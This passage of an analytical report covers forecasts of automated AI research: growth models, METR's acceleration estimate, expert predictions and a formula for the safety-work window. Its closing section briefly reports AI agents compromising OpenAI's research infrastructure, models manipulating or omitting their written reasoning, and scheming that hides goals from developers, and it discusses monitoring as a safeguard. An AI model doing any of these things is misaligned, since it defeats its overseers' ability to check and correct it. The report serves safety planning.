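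The feedback operates through *f*. Better software raises effective compute (*C* × *S*), which lets AI do more tasks. People can then concentrate on the remaining tasks, so software improves faster than it otherwise would.

Kwa made three deliberately conservative assumptions:

- **No faster-than-exponential growth in the time horizon.** The model doesn't use the time horizon at all. It starts from the fivefold yearly growth in software efficiency.
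- **No full automation.** The share *f* approaches 100% but never gets there.
- **No substitution between tasks.** Extra AI work on automated tasks can't make up for a lack of human work on the others.

The model combines labor and compute in the Cobb-Douglas form that Cotra also uses, so more of one can always make up for a shortage of the other. This choice also brings the date forward.

Kwa drew parameters at random from these ranges, with values near the middle more likely, and ran the model many times. The median date for 99% automation was in 2032 (his note gives both mid-2032 and late 2032). By 2035, research output was typically 300 to 3,000 times its starting level. He puts little weight on the exact date because he had not thought hard about the parameter values. But he concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls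 or somebody deliberately slows it.

The date depends most on *β* and *v*. With *β* at 0.9, near the top of its range, the median moves to 2034. Slow automation alone delays the median to 2036 only if 1/*v* is above 3.6, the value at which effective compute must grow 37-fold to raise the automated share from 50% to 73%. The split between *α* and *ζ* matters little because labor and compute both grow quickly in the model.

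The feedback also has a fairly modest effect on the date. At the middle of Kwa's ranges, 99% automation would arrive in late 2031 if the growth rates of January 2026 continued. If automation didn't speed up research, that date would slip by about two years, because new ideas get harder to find and staff and chips grow more slowly. A rough calculation with his equations suggests that the feedback brings the date forward again by less than a year. Most of the rise in research output by 2035 also comes from more chips and staff, which multiply it roughly 200-fold, while automation multiplies it by another two or three.

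Kwa would have liked to test the model on earlier years, but AI automated too little research before 2025 for that to reveal much.

### How much faster research goes at each level of automation

The feedback is weak in this model because *α* is small. Automation multiplies research output by the labor speed-up, 1 / (1 − *f*), raised to the power *α*:

| Share automated | Labor multiplied by | Output if *α* = 0.1 | Output if *α* = 0.2 | Output if *α* = 0.35 | Output if *α* = 0.5 |
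|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1.07 | 1.15 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 90% | 10 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| 99% | 100 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 5 | 10 |

Kwa's range for *α* is about 0.1 to 0.35. With compute held fixed, 99% automation makes research only two and a half times as productive if *α* is 0.2, and ten times as productive if *α* is 0.5, which corresponds to Cotra's equal weights for labor and experiments.

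Companies' spending gives some idea of the right weight for researchers' labor. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company divides its budget sensibly, an input's share of spending should roughly match its weight in producing research. They cite a 2024 estimate that researchers' pay made up around a third of the cost of developing leading models. That favors a weight at the top of Kwa's range and below Cotra's.

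METR's later findings at Anthropic are hard to reconcile with a low *α*. If AI has made overall progress 1.7 times as fast, then at Kwa's growth rates software must be improving about 2.1 times as fast as it would without AI. That requires a labor uplift of 4.5 if *α* is 0.5, 8.5 if *α* is 0.35, and 42 if *α* is 0.2. Nobody reports an uplift of 42. So either labor matters more than Kwa's middle values imply, or AI also helps in ways his model omits, such as choosing better experiments, or METR attributed too much of the acceleration to AI.

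### The AI Futures Model

Kwa's model is a simplification of the AI Futures Model, which had 33 parameters when he wrote. The main structural difference is that the larger model treats coding and research taste as separate skills. Automating coding lets a company implement experiments faster, but the company has limited compute to run them on, so each further improvement in coding helps less. Better research taste makes each experiment more useful. In the larger model, taste therefore accounts for most of the acceleration after the Automated Coder (AC) milestone.

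A simulated path runs to AC, then to the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), then to superintelligence. After SAR, progress in the model depends on how quickly AI's taste improves relative to how quickly good ideas run out. If taste improves fast enough, each doubling of capability takes less time than the last, even without more chips. Otherwise the acceleration fades, and further progress requires more compute.

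The original version estimated the date of AC from the time horizon. Reaching AC required many doublings of that horizon, so a small change in the assumed difficulty of each doubling added up. A different guess for that parameter could move the date by about two decades.

The required horizon was also a guess. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had cut his estimate of it from three years to one (at 80% reliability) because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. He had also shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four. His median for AC moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

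In August, Lifland and colleagues began giving more weight to coding uplift, meaning how many times faster AI makes software engineers. Uplift is harder to measure than the time horizon, but there is less doubt about what level corresponds to AC. The model otherwise changed little. It still leaves out AI's effects on chip design and manufacturing, which could make progress after AC faster than in the simulations.

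### Keeping only the simulations that match METR's estimate

Lifland and colleagues estimated that METR's report on Anthropic implied AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, their model had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November 2026, even with Kokotajlo's parameters, the most aggressive set.

Kokotajlo's August inputs largely explain the low figure. He estimated that AI made coding twice as fast (an uplift of 2), and that the uplift minus 1 was doubling every five months. That gives a coding uplift of about 2.5 by mid-November. Even if AI had helped as much with all other research labor, the overall acceleration would have been only about 1.3 on Cotra's assumptions. A path could reach 1.7 only if the uplift was much higher than he thought or labor mattered unusually much.

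In November, the group kept the model and its parameter ranges but discarded the simulated paths that did not match an AI-driven acceleration of 1.7. Among the remaining paths, the median date for SAR was February 2027. These paths reach SAR sooner than a straight extrapolation of research taste because they include further acceleration from automation and usually start from a higher level. In the typical path, AI systems already had the research taste of the company's median human researcher by September 2026.

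The group then also required the acceleration to have been 1.2 in May, which moved the dates later. Paths that pass through 1.7 in November have typically risen more steeply than from 1.2 to 1.7 over those months, so the extra condition favors slower growth.

Filtering is a sensible way to use new evidence, but there are two reasons to be wary of the February date. The surviving paths come from the edge of the model's original forecast range. And if the forecast was off because the model's structure is wrong, its most extreme parameter settings may not be a good guide to what happens next. Lifland and colleagues looked for the source of the error in both the parameters and the structure, but reached no strong conclusion.

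The other reason is that conditioning on 1.7 treats an uncertain estimate as exact. METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration of 1.3, which would put AI's part at around 1.25. To use invented numbers, if 4% of the original paths had an acceleration near 1.7, 30% had one near 1.25, and METR's evidence was twice as likely at 1.7 as at 1.25, the slower paths would still be almost four times as probable. A forecaster who distrusts the original model has good reason to give its 4% less weight than this calculation does, but some weight still seems right, and it would make the median later than February 2027.

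### When an acceleration sustains itself

AI can make research much faster without starting a self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if progress keeps getting faster even when outside inputs, such as human staff and chips, stop growing.

The simplest case is a company where AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from a standard economic model of research. With *S* again for software efficiency, it is

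*S*′ = *δ* × *L*^*λ* × *S*^(1 − *β*),

where *δ* is a constant and *λ* measures how much extra labor helps. It is below 1 if researchers duplicate some of each other's work. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so *L* equals *C* × *S*. Substituting this into the equation gives

*S*′ = *δ* × *C*^*λ* × *S*^(1 + *λ* − *β*).

Software improves at an increasing percentage rate if the last exponent is above 1, which happens when *λ* is greater than *β*. The ratio *λ*/*β* is called the returns to software research. When it is above 1, the extra AI researchers more than make up for the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas. The table below assumes that *β* is 0.5 and that the first doubling of software efficiency takes six months.

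| Returns to software research | Time for the second doubling | Time for eight doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.1 months | 7.9 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 4 years |
| 1.5 | 5 months | 2.4 years |

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* expresses a similar condition as a "recursive reproduction number", by analogy with epidemics.

This 2026 paper adds that a company can pass the threshold before any acceleration is visible, and can make rapid progress without passing it.

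If progress has been steady, the returns equal the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Eth and Davidson measured effort by the number of human researchers and concluded in 2025 that software was probably improving faster than effort was growing, which puts the returns above one. Cunningham and colleagues count chips as well as staff. Both had been growing about threefold a year, as had software efficiency on the estimate they chose, so they put the returns at one, the threshold. They also list a newer estimate that software efficiency grows tenfold a year, which would make the returns about two.

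AI does only part of the research today, so Cunningham and colleagues use a more general condition. They multiply the returns by how much each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research effort, and by how many points better software adds. The acceleration sustains itself if the product is above one. With their values, this requires each additional point to make research at least 15% more productive.

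The actual figure seems to have been lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little or no measurable help. If AI now makes staff four times as productive, as Anthropic's survey suggested, each point has added about 9% to their productivity. That is too high an estimate of the effect on research, because the survey probably overstates the gain and labor is only part of research effort. If labor has half the weight in research effort, the figure drops to 4.4%.

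But the 15% threshold is not firm either. It would be about 7% with tenfold growth in software efficiency and nothing else changed. The 9% is also an average over a period when each point was probably becoming more valuable. In a note on the paper, Cunningham and colleagues call the effect of capabilities on algorithmic progress the most uncertain link, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

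Better measurements would be of limited help. Ord shows that returns above one over some period are evidence of a coming explosion but can't establish it, because the returns may change later.

### Scarce compute for experiments

The most serious objection to a rapid acceleration is that AI researchers would have to share a limited supply of chips for their experiments. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a company can run more experiments on the same chips.

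Kwa's ranges show roughly how much depends on this reply. Suppose AI does all the research and the number of useful experiments depends only on the number of chips. Better software then adds labor but no experiments, so the returns are *α*/*β*. Since *α* is at most 0.35 and *β* is at least 0.3, this is nearly always below one, and the acceleration fades. If better software also makes experiments proportionally cheaper, the returns are (*α* + *ζ*)/*β*, which is usually above one because *α* + *ζ* is at least 0.8. The second calculation may be too optimistic, because past progress already benefited from cheaper experiments, and an estimate of *β* from past data may include that benefit.

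Small experiments may also miss improvements that matter at larger scales. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that many algorithmic improvements have helped large training runs much more than small ones. If so, a company has to test ideas at close to full scale, and each test gets more expensive as its models grow. But companies may have found these improvements because they were expanding their training runs and looked for methods that suited larger ones. In that case, researchers with a fixed supply of chips might find other improvements.

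The AI Futures Model makes compute a slightly tighter limit on research output than Kwa does. If labor has a weight of 0.2, a hundredfold increase in labor doubles output under the model's median assumption and raises it 2.5-fold under Kwa's. This small gap widens as labor increases. Even infinite labor would raise output only 4.4-fold under the model's median assumption, while Kwa's puts no upper limit on output.

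There is little direct evidence on how well labor can replace experiment compute, and Cunningham and colleagues describe an attempt to estimate it as inconclusive. The best test would be for a company to give its teams randomly chosen amounts of each, but this would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

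Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, suggests that compute for experiments probably drove some of Anthropic's recent acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but training and experiments are different uses of chips. If Tadepalli is right, AI's own contribution was less than 1.7, and the filtered model starts from too high a figure. Future acceleration would also depend more on how quickly Anthropic can get chips.

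### Training time

Research can go no faster than the loop from one model to the next, the length of which Ord calls the generation time. In an example he takes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. They then run twice as fast themselves, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. After four years there would have been infinitely many doublings.

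In some economic models with returns above one, capability becomes infinite by a fixed date, but only because the time between generations shrinks towards zero. If training a new model always takes at least three months, there can be no more than four generations a year, so capability stays finite at any date, although each generation might be a far bigger improvement than the last. Eth and Davidson point out that better algorithms can also shorten training runs. Ord agrees, but expects each kind of improvement loop to reach a minimum length. An AI system can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but he doubts that this would improve it much without changes to the underlying model.

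He considers it plausible that growth would speed up while the loop shortens, then settle into a much faster exponential, and eventually level off. That would still be dangerous even without a mathematical explosion, because if research went ten times as fast as people alone could manage, each year would bring a decade of progress. He suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times so that forecasters can see how much further the loop could shorten.

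The AI Futures Model did not account for training time until August 2026, when Lifland and colleagues began to simulate the training of the leading model. In the simulation, new algorithms help only after the company has trained a model with them. This change lowered the forecast probability of very fast progress after AC.

### Harder ideas

All of these models already include the growing difficulty of finding ideas, as *β*, so the objection is about how large *β* is. In industries from farming to semiconductors, companies have needed more and more research effort to keep progress steady. Eth and Davidson accept that the same is true of AI software, but argue that the number of AI researchers could grow quickly enough to compensate.

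A single value of *β* may also hide the possibility that AI might quickly use up the improvements it is good at finding. Cunningham and colleagues give a model with two algorithms, only one of which AI can improve. If each accounts for half the cost of training, AI could at most halve that cost, and further progress would depend on improving the other algorithm. Some algorithms also have little room for improvement. For example, a program that already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum efficiency can only get twice as fast. The result would be a temporary growth spurt that looks like self-sustaining acceleration while it lasts. The spurt could resume if AI learned to improve the other algorithm.

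AI may also get much better at AI research without improving as much at everything else. A computer can often check the results of research on algorithms, while many other skills require data that companies would have to collect outside the laboratory. Tadepalli notes that people who expect a long wait for superintelligence often make this argument, and that METR's findings at Anthropic, which are evidence about how soon SAR might arrive, do not address it. The AI Futures Model's dates for Top-Expert-Dominating AI depend on a very rough conversion from skill at AI research to skill at other work.

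## Weighing expert forecasts and their record

Forecasters often adjust the dates their models produce. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's model, with Brendan Halstead's settings, gave a 70% chance that an Automated Coder (AC) would arrive by January 2030. Lifland and colleagues reported that Halstead thought this was too confident and lowered his own forecast to 60%. Such an adjustment can account for factors the model leaves out, but nobody else can retrace it. To judge an expert's forecast, a reader has to check exactly what the expert predicted, on what evidence, and how well similar forecasts have done.

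### What forecasters expected in 2026

In issue 455 of his newsletter *Import AI*, published in May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of "no-human-involved AI R&D" by the end of 2028 at 60% or higher. He defined this as an AI system that "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor", so he seems to be forecasting what AI will be able to do, whether or not a company lets it. The definition also sets no minimum speed. Clark argued that AI mostly advances through routine engineering, where researchers scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. AI systems could therefore advance the field without brilliant ideas, though more slowly than with them. He put the chance for 2027 at only 30%, because he thought some of the research needs creativity that AI had not yet clearly shown.

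Most of the other prominent forecasts date from November 2026, after METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Lifland and colleagues all came to expect a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027. Mowshowitz put the chance of a SAR that year somewhat below 50%. If nobody slows AI development, he would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to a SAR by the end of 2028.

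Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined the board of OpenAI, where he used to lead alignment work. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), he spoke as a private citizen. He gave about a one-in-three chance that superintelligence, meaning AI systems much better than people at almost everything, will arrive within a year if developers do not slow down. He also put the risk of an AI takeover within a year nearer to 10% than to 1%.

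In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expected AI as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months. His main reason was how quickly AI had gone from struggling with school competitions to solving famous open problems in mathematics. Earlier in the year, he would have said that superintelligence was most of a decade away.

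| Forecaster | Month in 2026 | Milestone | Forecast | Assumes no deliberate slowdown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark | May | AI that could build its own successor without people | 30% for 2027; 60% or more by the end of 2028 | Not stated |
| Lifland and colleagues | November | SAR | Likely in 2027 | Yes |
| Lifland and colleagues | November | Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | 35–65% before 2028 | Yes |
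| Patel | November | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030, possibly in 2027 | Not stated |
| Christiano, speaking to Patel | November | AI much better than people at almost everything | About one in three within a year | Yes |
| Mowshowitz | November | SAR | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 | Yes |
| Ege Erdil, speaking to Patel | November | A software-only intelligence explosion | 10–20% within three years | Not stated |

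### Why some researchers expect a longer wait

Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, debated Kokotajlo in late November in the episode *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). Erdil said they disagreed mainly about the software-only feedback loop. For that loop to produce an explosion, AI systems with a fixed supply of chips and roughly fixed real-world data would have to improve their own software a very long way before the gains ran out. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to make this likely, while Kokotajlo puts the probability above 50%.

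Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, but by the end of 2027 he expects AI to beat any video game on the online store Steam and to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. He and Kokotajlo agreed that the gap between their probabilities was not huge, and that even the lower probability justified serious preparation.

Other sceptics doubt that AI research is as easy to score as mathematics. Cindy Wu objected on X that before anyone can improve a score, somebody has to define one that captures real progress and that AI systems can't game. She considers defining that score most of the work of building general AI.

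In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) replied that good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen and how quickly an AI masters an unfamiliar video game. In a study he helped fund, changes in data explained more of the progress in pretraining (the first, largest stage of training) since 2019 than changes in model design did. But most of the gains in data came from better filtering and AI-generated text, which machine-learning researchers can work on without being experts in anything else.

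That answer is good for pretraining, where prediction error is easy to measure and clearly useful, but less convincing for choosing which projects should get months of scarce compute, because a company may not learn for a long time whether it chose well.

Toby Ord's caution about mathematics supports the same conclusion. In a passage that Patel quotes, he writes that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of study. Patel answers that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven with a million-dollar reward, without those abilities. He adds that AI companies care whether a training method works and have little use for theory for its own sake. If Patel is right, AI could do most AI research while still lacking a skill that mathematicians prize.

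### Surveys, interviews and a workshop

Forecasters who publish their views may be unusual, so it helps to ask a wider group the same questions. The main studies that did this for automated AI research took place in summer 2025, more than a year before METR's report on Anthropic.

METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot with eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting world events. They estimated how likely automated research was to rapidly accelerate AI progress, and how various hypothetical test results would change their estimates. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the median expert gave a 20% chance that six years of AI progress would be compressed into two, and the median superforecaster gave 8%.

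Making six years of progress in two means going three times as fast as before for two years. METR's later estimate for Anthropic was about twice the old speed, over one year and at one company, so that had not happened by November 2026, though it looks more likely than it did in 2025. With only eighteen participants, the gap between 20% and 8% could also depend on who happened to take part.

Interviews give a better idea of why researchers disagree. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers and, in August and September 2025, interviewed the 25 who agreed. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but sixteen expressed some doubt about explosive growth. Eleven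 raised compute as a possible limit, and five raised data.

Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers said they had watched earlier objections fail one after another. More sceptical participants noted that companies have investors to impress, and academics said that their culture rewards criticism and that talking about an intelligence explosion can make someone look like a crackpot. People who already believe in fast progress are also more likely to join an AI company. Company staff therefore have better information but also stronger reasons to be biased, and the interviews can't show which matters more.

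These were not a random sample of AI researchers, and Field and colleagues do not claim to have found a consensus. They also defined automated research loosely, borrowing the term ASARA from Eth and Davidson but applying it to any AI system able to "meaningfully contribute" to developing leading models. Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems clearly met that definition by September 2026, though they were far from handling the whole development cycle alone.

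The participants named evidence that would change their minds. Several pointed to METR's time horizon, and one suggested it might need another five doublings to reach 40 hours. By November 2026, the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a work week. Another participant suggested watching for a tenfold uplift to researchers, which Anthropic's staff now informally report but nobody has measured well. Repeating the interviews today would show whether people change their views when they see the evidence they asked for.

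Participants in the July 2025 workshop that Toner and colleagues described broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion is possible and that people should prepare for one now, but the workshop produced no dates or probabilities. They disagreed about whether AI systems that automate AI research would soon be good at everything else. That depends partly on how much data the systems need to learn a new task and how many slow real-world experiments the task requires. A forecaster can therefore expect a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027 and still expect AI that matches top human experts at nearly all cognitive tasks (TED-AI) to take several more years.

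The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a large regular panel called LEAP, whose questions are easier to check. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take an expert at least eight hours. The median answer was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public.

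All three dates already look late. AI had reached three hours at 80% success by April 2026. Even at METR's original doubling time of seven months, it would reach eight hours around February 2027. The superforecasters came closer than the experts, though experts usually predict more progress where the two groups disagree, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

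### How accurate earlier forecasts were

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd found that readers would have done fairly well if they had interpreted the leaders' "six months" as six to eighteen months.

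| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
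| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| When AI would solve an open problem of Millennium Prize standing | About 2054 (median of more than 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 |

Todd says his forecasts were wrong partly because he often predicted something halfway between the old trend and the faster one seen since 2024. In early 2025, when nobody knew whether the faster trend would last, this was his way of handling the uncertainty, but the faster trend continued.

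Many forecasters probably hedged in the same way, in which case these misses are largely one mistake repeated across many forecasts. They are good evidence that people adjusted too slowly to the faster trend, but weaker evidence that forecasts of a SAR are also too late, because when a SAR arrives depends on research taste and on feedback that benchmarks barely test. Most forecasters also correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

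### How one group changed its dates

The AI Futures Project has published its reasons each time it changed its forecasts, so its record is unusually easy to follow. The record begins with the scenario in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, coding agents in the scenario become good enough in 2027 to set off an intelligence explosion, which passes human level around the middle of that year and reaches superintelligence by early 2028.

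The group considered 2027 the single most likely year for human-level AI, but its members' medians were later. This is possible because the most likely year may have only, say, a 20% chance, with most of the remaining probability spread over later years. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder, a milestone slightly harder than AC, was 2030, though his model gave December 2028.

| Published | Milestone | Forecast | Main reason given |
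|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Human-level AI | 2027 the most likely year; medians later | Trends, war games and expert feedback |
| December 2025 | Full automation of coding | The new model's date was three to five years later than the old one's | Less speed-up from AI before coding is fully automated |
| April 2026 | AC | Kokotajlo: from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland: from early 2032 to mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons; for Kokotajlo, also how good Claude Opus 4.6 was |
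| August 2026 | AC | Slightly earlier | Coding uplift and company revenue gave dates similar to those from time horizons |
| November 2026 | SAR | Likely in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance before 2029 | METR's estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic |

The April and November rows give Kokotajlo's dates for different milestones, so the shift from mid-2028 to 2027 is not a like-for-like comparison. The April date is for replacing programmers, while the November date is for replacing researchers as well, which is harder. For SAR alone, his median moved about a year earlier in less than three months.

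In December 2025, the AI Futures Project moved its dates later, largely because it had lowered its estimate of how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated. Eleven months later, evidence of such an early speed-up led it to move the dates earlier.

The group has also graded its scenario. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. At 65%, the events the scenario places in 2027 would take place from late 2027 to mid-2029.

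A commenter on the blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% figure mostly reflects measures with no direct link to AI's real-world abilities, such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The group itself estimated that AI's uplift to research was only 17% of what it had predicted. A member of the group replied by pointing to revenue, which was by then ahead of the scenario.

In November, the group estimated that AI's effect on the pace of research was five months ahead of the scenario, though it had previously been the measure furthest behind. AI's contribution may really have grown that quickly in 2026, but both the earlier low estimate and the later high one are rough, and an error in either could make the change look larger than it was.

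### Did forecasters overreact to METR's report?

Mowshowitz welcomed the shift towards earlier dates but worried that some people had taken it too far, treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a possibility. There are good grounds for that worry, because METR's report covers one company, and METR could not publish most of its best evidence or rule out a speed-up as small as 1.3 times. Lifland and colleagues called the report the biggest single influence on their new dates, which they published within a week.

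If a hypothetical forecaster raised their probability of a SAR in 2027 from 20% to 55% after reading the report, that shift would be justified only if the report were about five times as likely to appear if a SAR arrives in 2027 as if one doesn't. That ratio seems high for an estimate that is also compatible with a modest speed-up, or with Anthropic catching up on a training method that OpenAI already had.

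But people who moved their dates a long way in November may have been correcting an earlier mistake. Mowshowitz also argues this. He thinks they should have made many of these changes well before November, and he questions whether they needed METR to confirm what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months about their own work.

The record offers him some support. Todd's comparison shows that most forecasters had been too slow. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that some company researchers they respected expected automated research sooner than they did and stood by that view, but the group gave this little weight. It then moved its dates earlier three times in a row. A forecaster who uses all the available evidence should not be able to guess which way the next revision will go, so three in a row suggests that the group was adjusting too little each time. This is weak evidence,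 because three revisions would all go in the same direction a quarter of the time even if each were equally likely to go either way.

Some of the recent changes don't depend on METR, either. Patel's views changed over three months, and AI's results in mathematics strongly influenced him. The companies' revenue is another fairly independent sign that models have become much more useful. However, Patel also asked Christiano why revenue growth was slowing if progress had doubled.

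The two arguments are compatible. Before November, forecasters already had good reason to move their dates earlier, and those who had done so had less to learn from METR. The part of the change that depends on an acceleration of 1.7 or more is still open to doubt. Forecasters can test for overreaction by asking what date they would have given if METR had reported 1.3. If they would still have said 2027, their forecast rests on other evidence. If they would have said 2029, their range of dates should be wide to reflect the uncertainty in METR's estimate.

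### Using forecasts that disagree

Some of the disagreement arises because the forecasts are for different milestones. Christiano's one in three was for AI much better than people at almost everything, while Lifland and colleagues' higher forecast, that it will probably arrive in 2027, was for a SAR. His forecast is more comparable to their 35–65% for TED-AI, which only has to match the best experts. His milestone is harder and his deadline slightly earlier, so these two forecasts are fairly close.

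Comparing the milestones can also reveal a larger disagreement. If a company would rather rely only on AI systems for research than on the world's best human researchers, its AI can presumably build a successor without human help. Clark's milestone should therefore arrive no later than SAR, yet he gave it only a 30% chance for 2027. Either he was much more cautious than Lifland and colleagues, or he would now give a higher probability after seeing the evidence from the rest of 2026.

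Many of these forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. If a forecaster gives a 50% chance of a SAR in 2027 on that assumption, and a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent it, the overall chance is 35%. The AI Futures Project adopted the assumption for all its forecasts only in August 2026. Before then, its members had not agreed on whether to allow for a slowdown, so the new convention may explain a small part of the later change in dates.

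Similar dates from several forecasters may be weaker evidence than they seem. Lifland and colleagues, Mowshowitz and Patel all cite the METR report, and they read and discuss one another's work. Thomas Larsen, a co-author of the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, helped Patel research and write his November essay and also co-wrote the workshop report. If METR's estimate were wrong, several of these forecasts would all shift to later dates. A forecast based on different evidence, such as company revenue or the rate of discovery outside the AI companies, adds more than another forecast based on the same report.

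Averaging probabilities is a better way to settle the remaining disagreement than averaging dates. Halfway between 2027 and 2040 is the middle of 2033, which neither Kokotajlo nor Erdil has picked out as especially likely. Erdil puts the chance of AI that outperforms every human expert before 2029 at about 20%, and Kokotajlo puts it at more than 50%. If Kokotajlo's figure is 60%, the average is 40%, which leaves a serious chance of both an early arrival and a much later one.

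Clark wrote that if automated research has not arrived by the end of 2028, the current approach to AI probably has some fundamental flaw that needs fixing. If he is right, the chance of it arriving in any given year drops sharply after 2028, and the wait could be long. Mowshowitz argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than we would have if the crucial events came in 2027, or if it fails when they come later.

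## Turning a date into an estimate of the time left for safety work

Estimating how long a safety team has requires adjusting the forecast date for automated research. The team may need its safeguard well before that date, and must leave time to install it. The team has more time if a company slows down. AI also speeds up research of every kind, so the amount of work that can be done in a month changes.

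### Choosing the deadline

Each safeguard has its own deadline, and many of these deadlines come before AI research is fully automated. Protection against theft has to work by the time a model worth stealing exists. Monitoring has to work before AI agents do research that people can no longer check. Methods for making AI systems trustworthy enough to run the research alone are not needed until a company is about to let them do so.

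Some of these deadlines may already have passed. *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a rough draft of a plan for a responsible AI company with a small lead. In that plan, serious danger begins roughly when AI makes AI R&D labor three times as fast. The company must then worry about scheming, in which an AI system hides its real goals from its developers. The evidence from Anthropic is consistent with AI making this labor three to ten times as fast, so by this standard, measures against scheming are needed now.

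OpenAI missed a deadline of this kind in the summer of 2026. When it discovered in July that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it was not yet monitoring every training run in which models used tools. It then had to stop work and install the missing safeguards.

A safeguard can also become less effective over time. Companies rely heavily on reading the reasoning that models write down as they work. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, warned in September that this method was becoming less reliable. Some models can manipulate their written reasoning, or finish complex tasks without writing any. A replacement must be ready by the time the old method stops working, however far automation has progressed.

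### The calculation

Once the deadline is fixed, the rest is addition and subtraction:

1. Take the time from now until the deadline, *T*.
2. Add the part of its lead over rivals that the company would spend on safety, *L*.
3. Add any delay that the rivals have agreed to share, *D*.
4. Subtract the time needed to put the safeguard in place once somebody has worked out how to build it, *S*.

The safety window is then

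*W* = *T* + *L* + *D* − *S*.

Suppose the deadline is the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), and a forecaster expects one in September 2027, nine months from now. The leading company is three months ahead and would use two of those months for safety work. A rule that binds all the leading companies postpones the deadline by another two months. Building, testing and installing the safeguard takes four months. That leaves 9 + 2 + 2 − 4 = 9 months for the research itself.

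A forecaster can easily count the same weeks twice. A company that slows down alone uses up its lead, so the delay belongs in *L*, not in *D*. The forecaster should also enter how far a pause pushes back the deadline, which can be much less than the length of the pause.

Forecasters rarely mention *S*, but OpenAI's experience suggests it is substantial even for methods that engineers already understand. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company isolated its research systems from the internet and from each other. Four weeks after the July shutdown, a significant number of workloads had still not moved to the new environments, although the company had made this a priority and was accepting costly delays. Safeguards also take compute to run. OpenAI estimated that monitoring required extra compute equal to about 20% of the compute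 being monitored.

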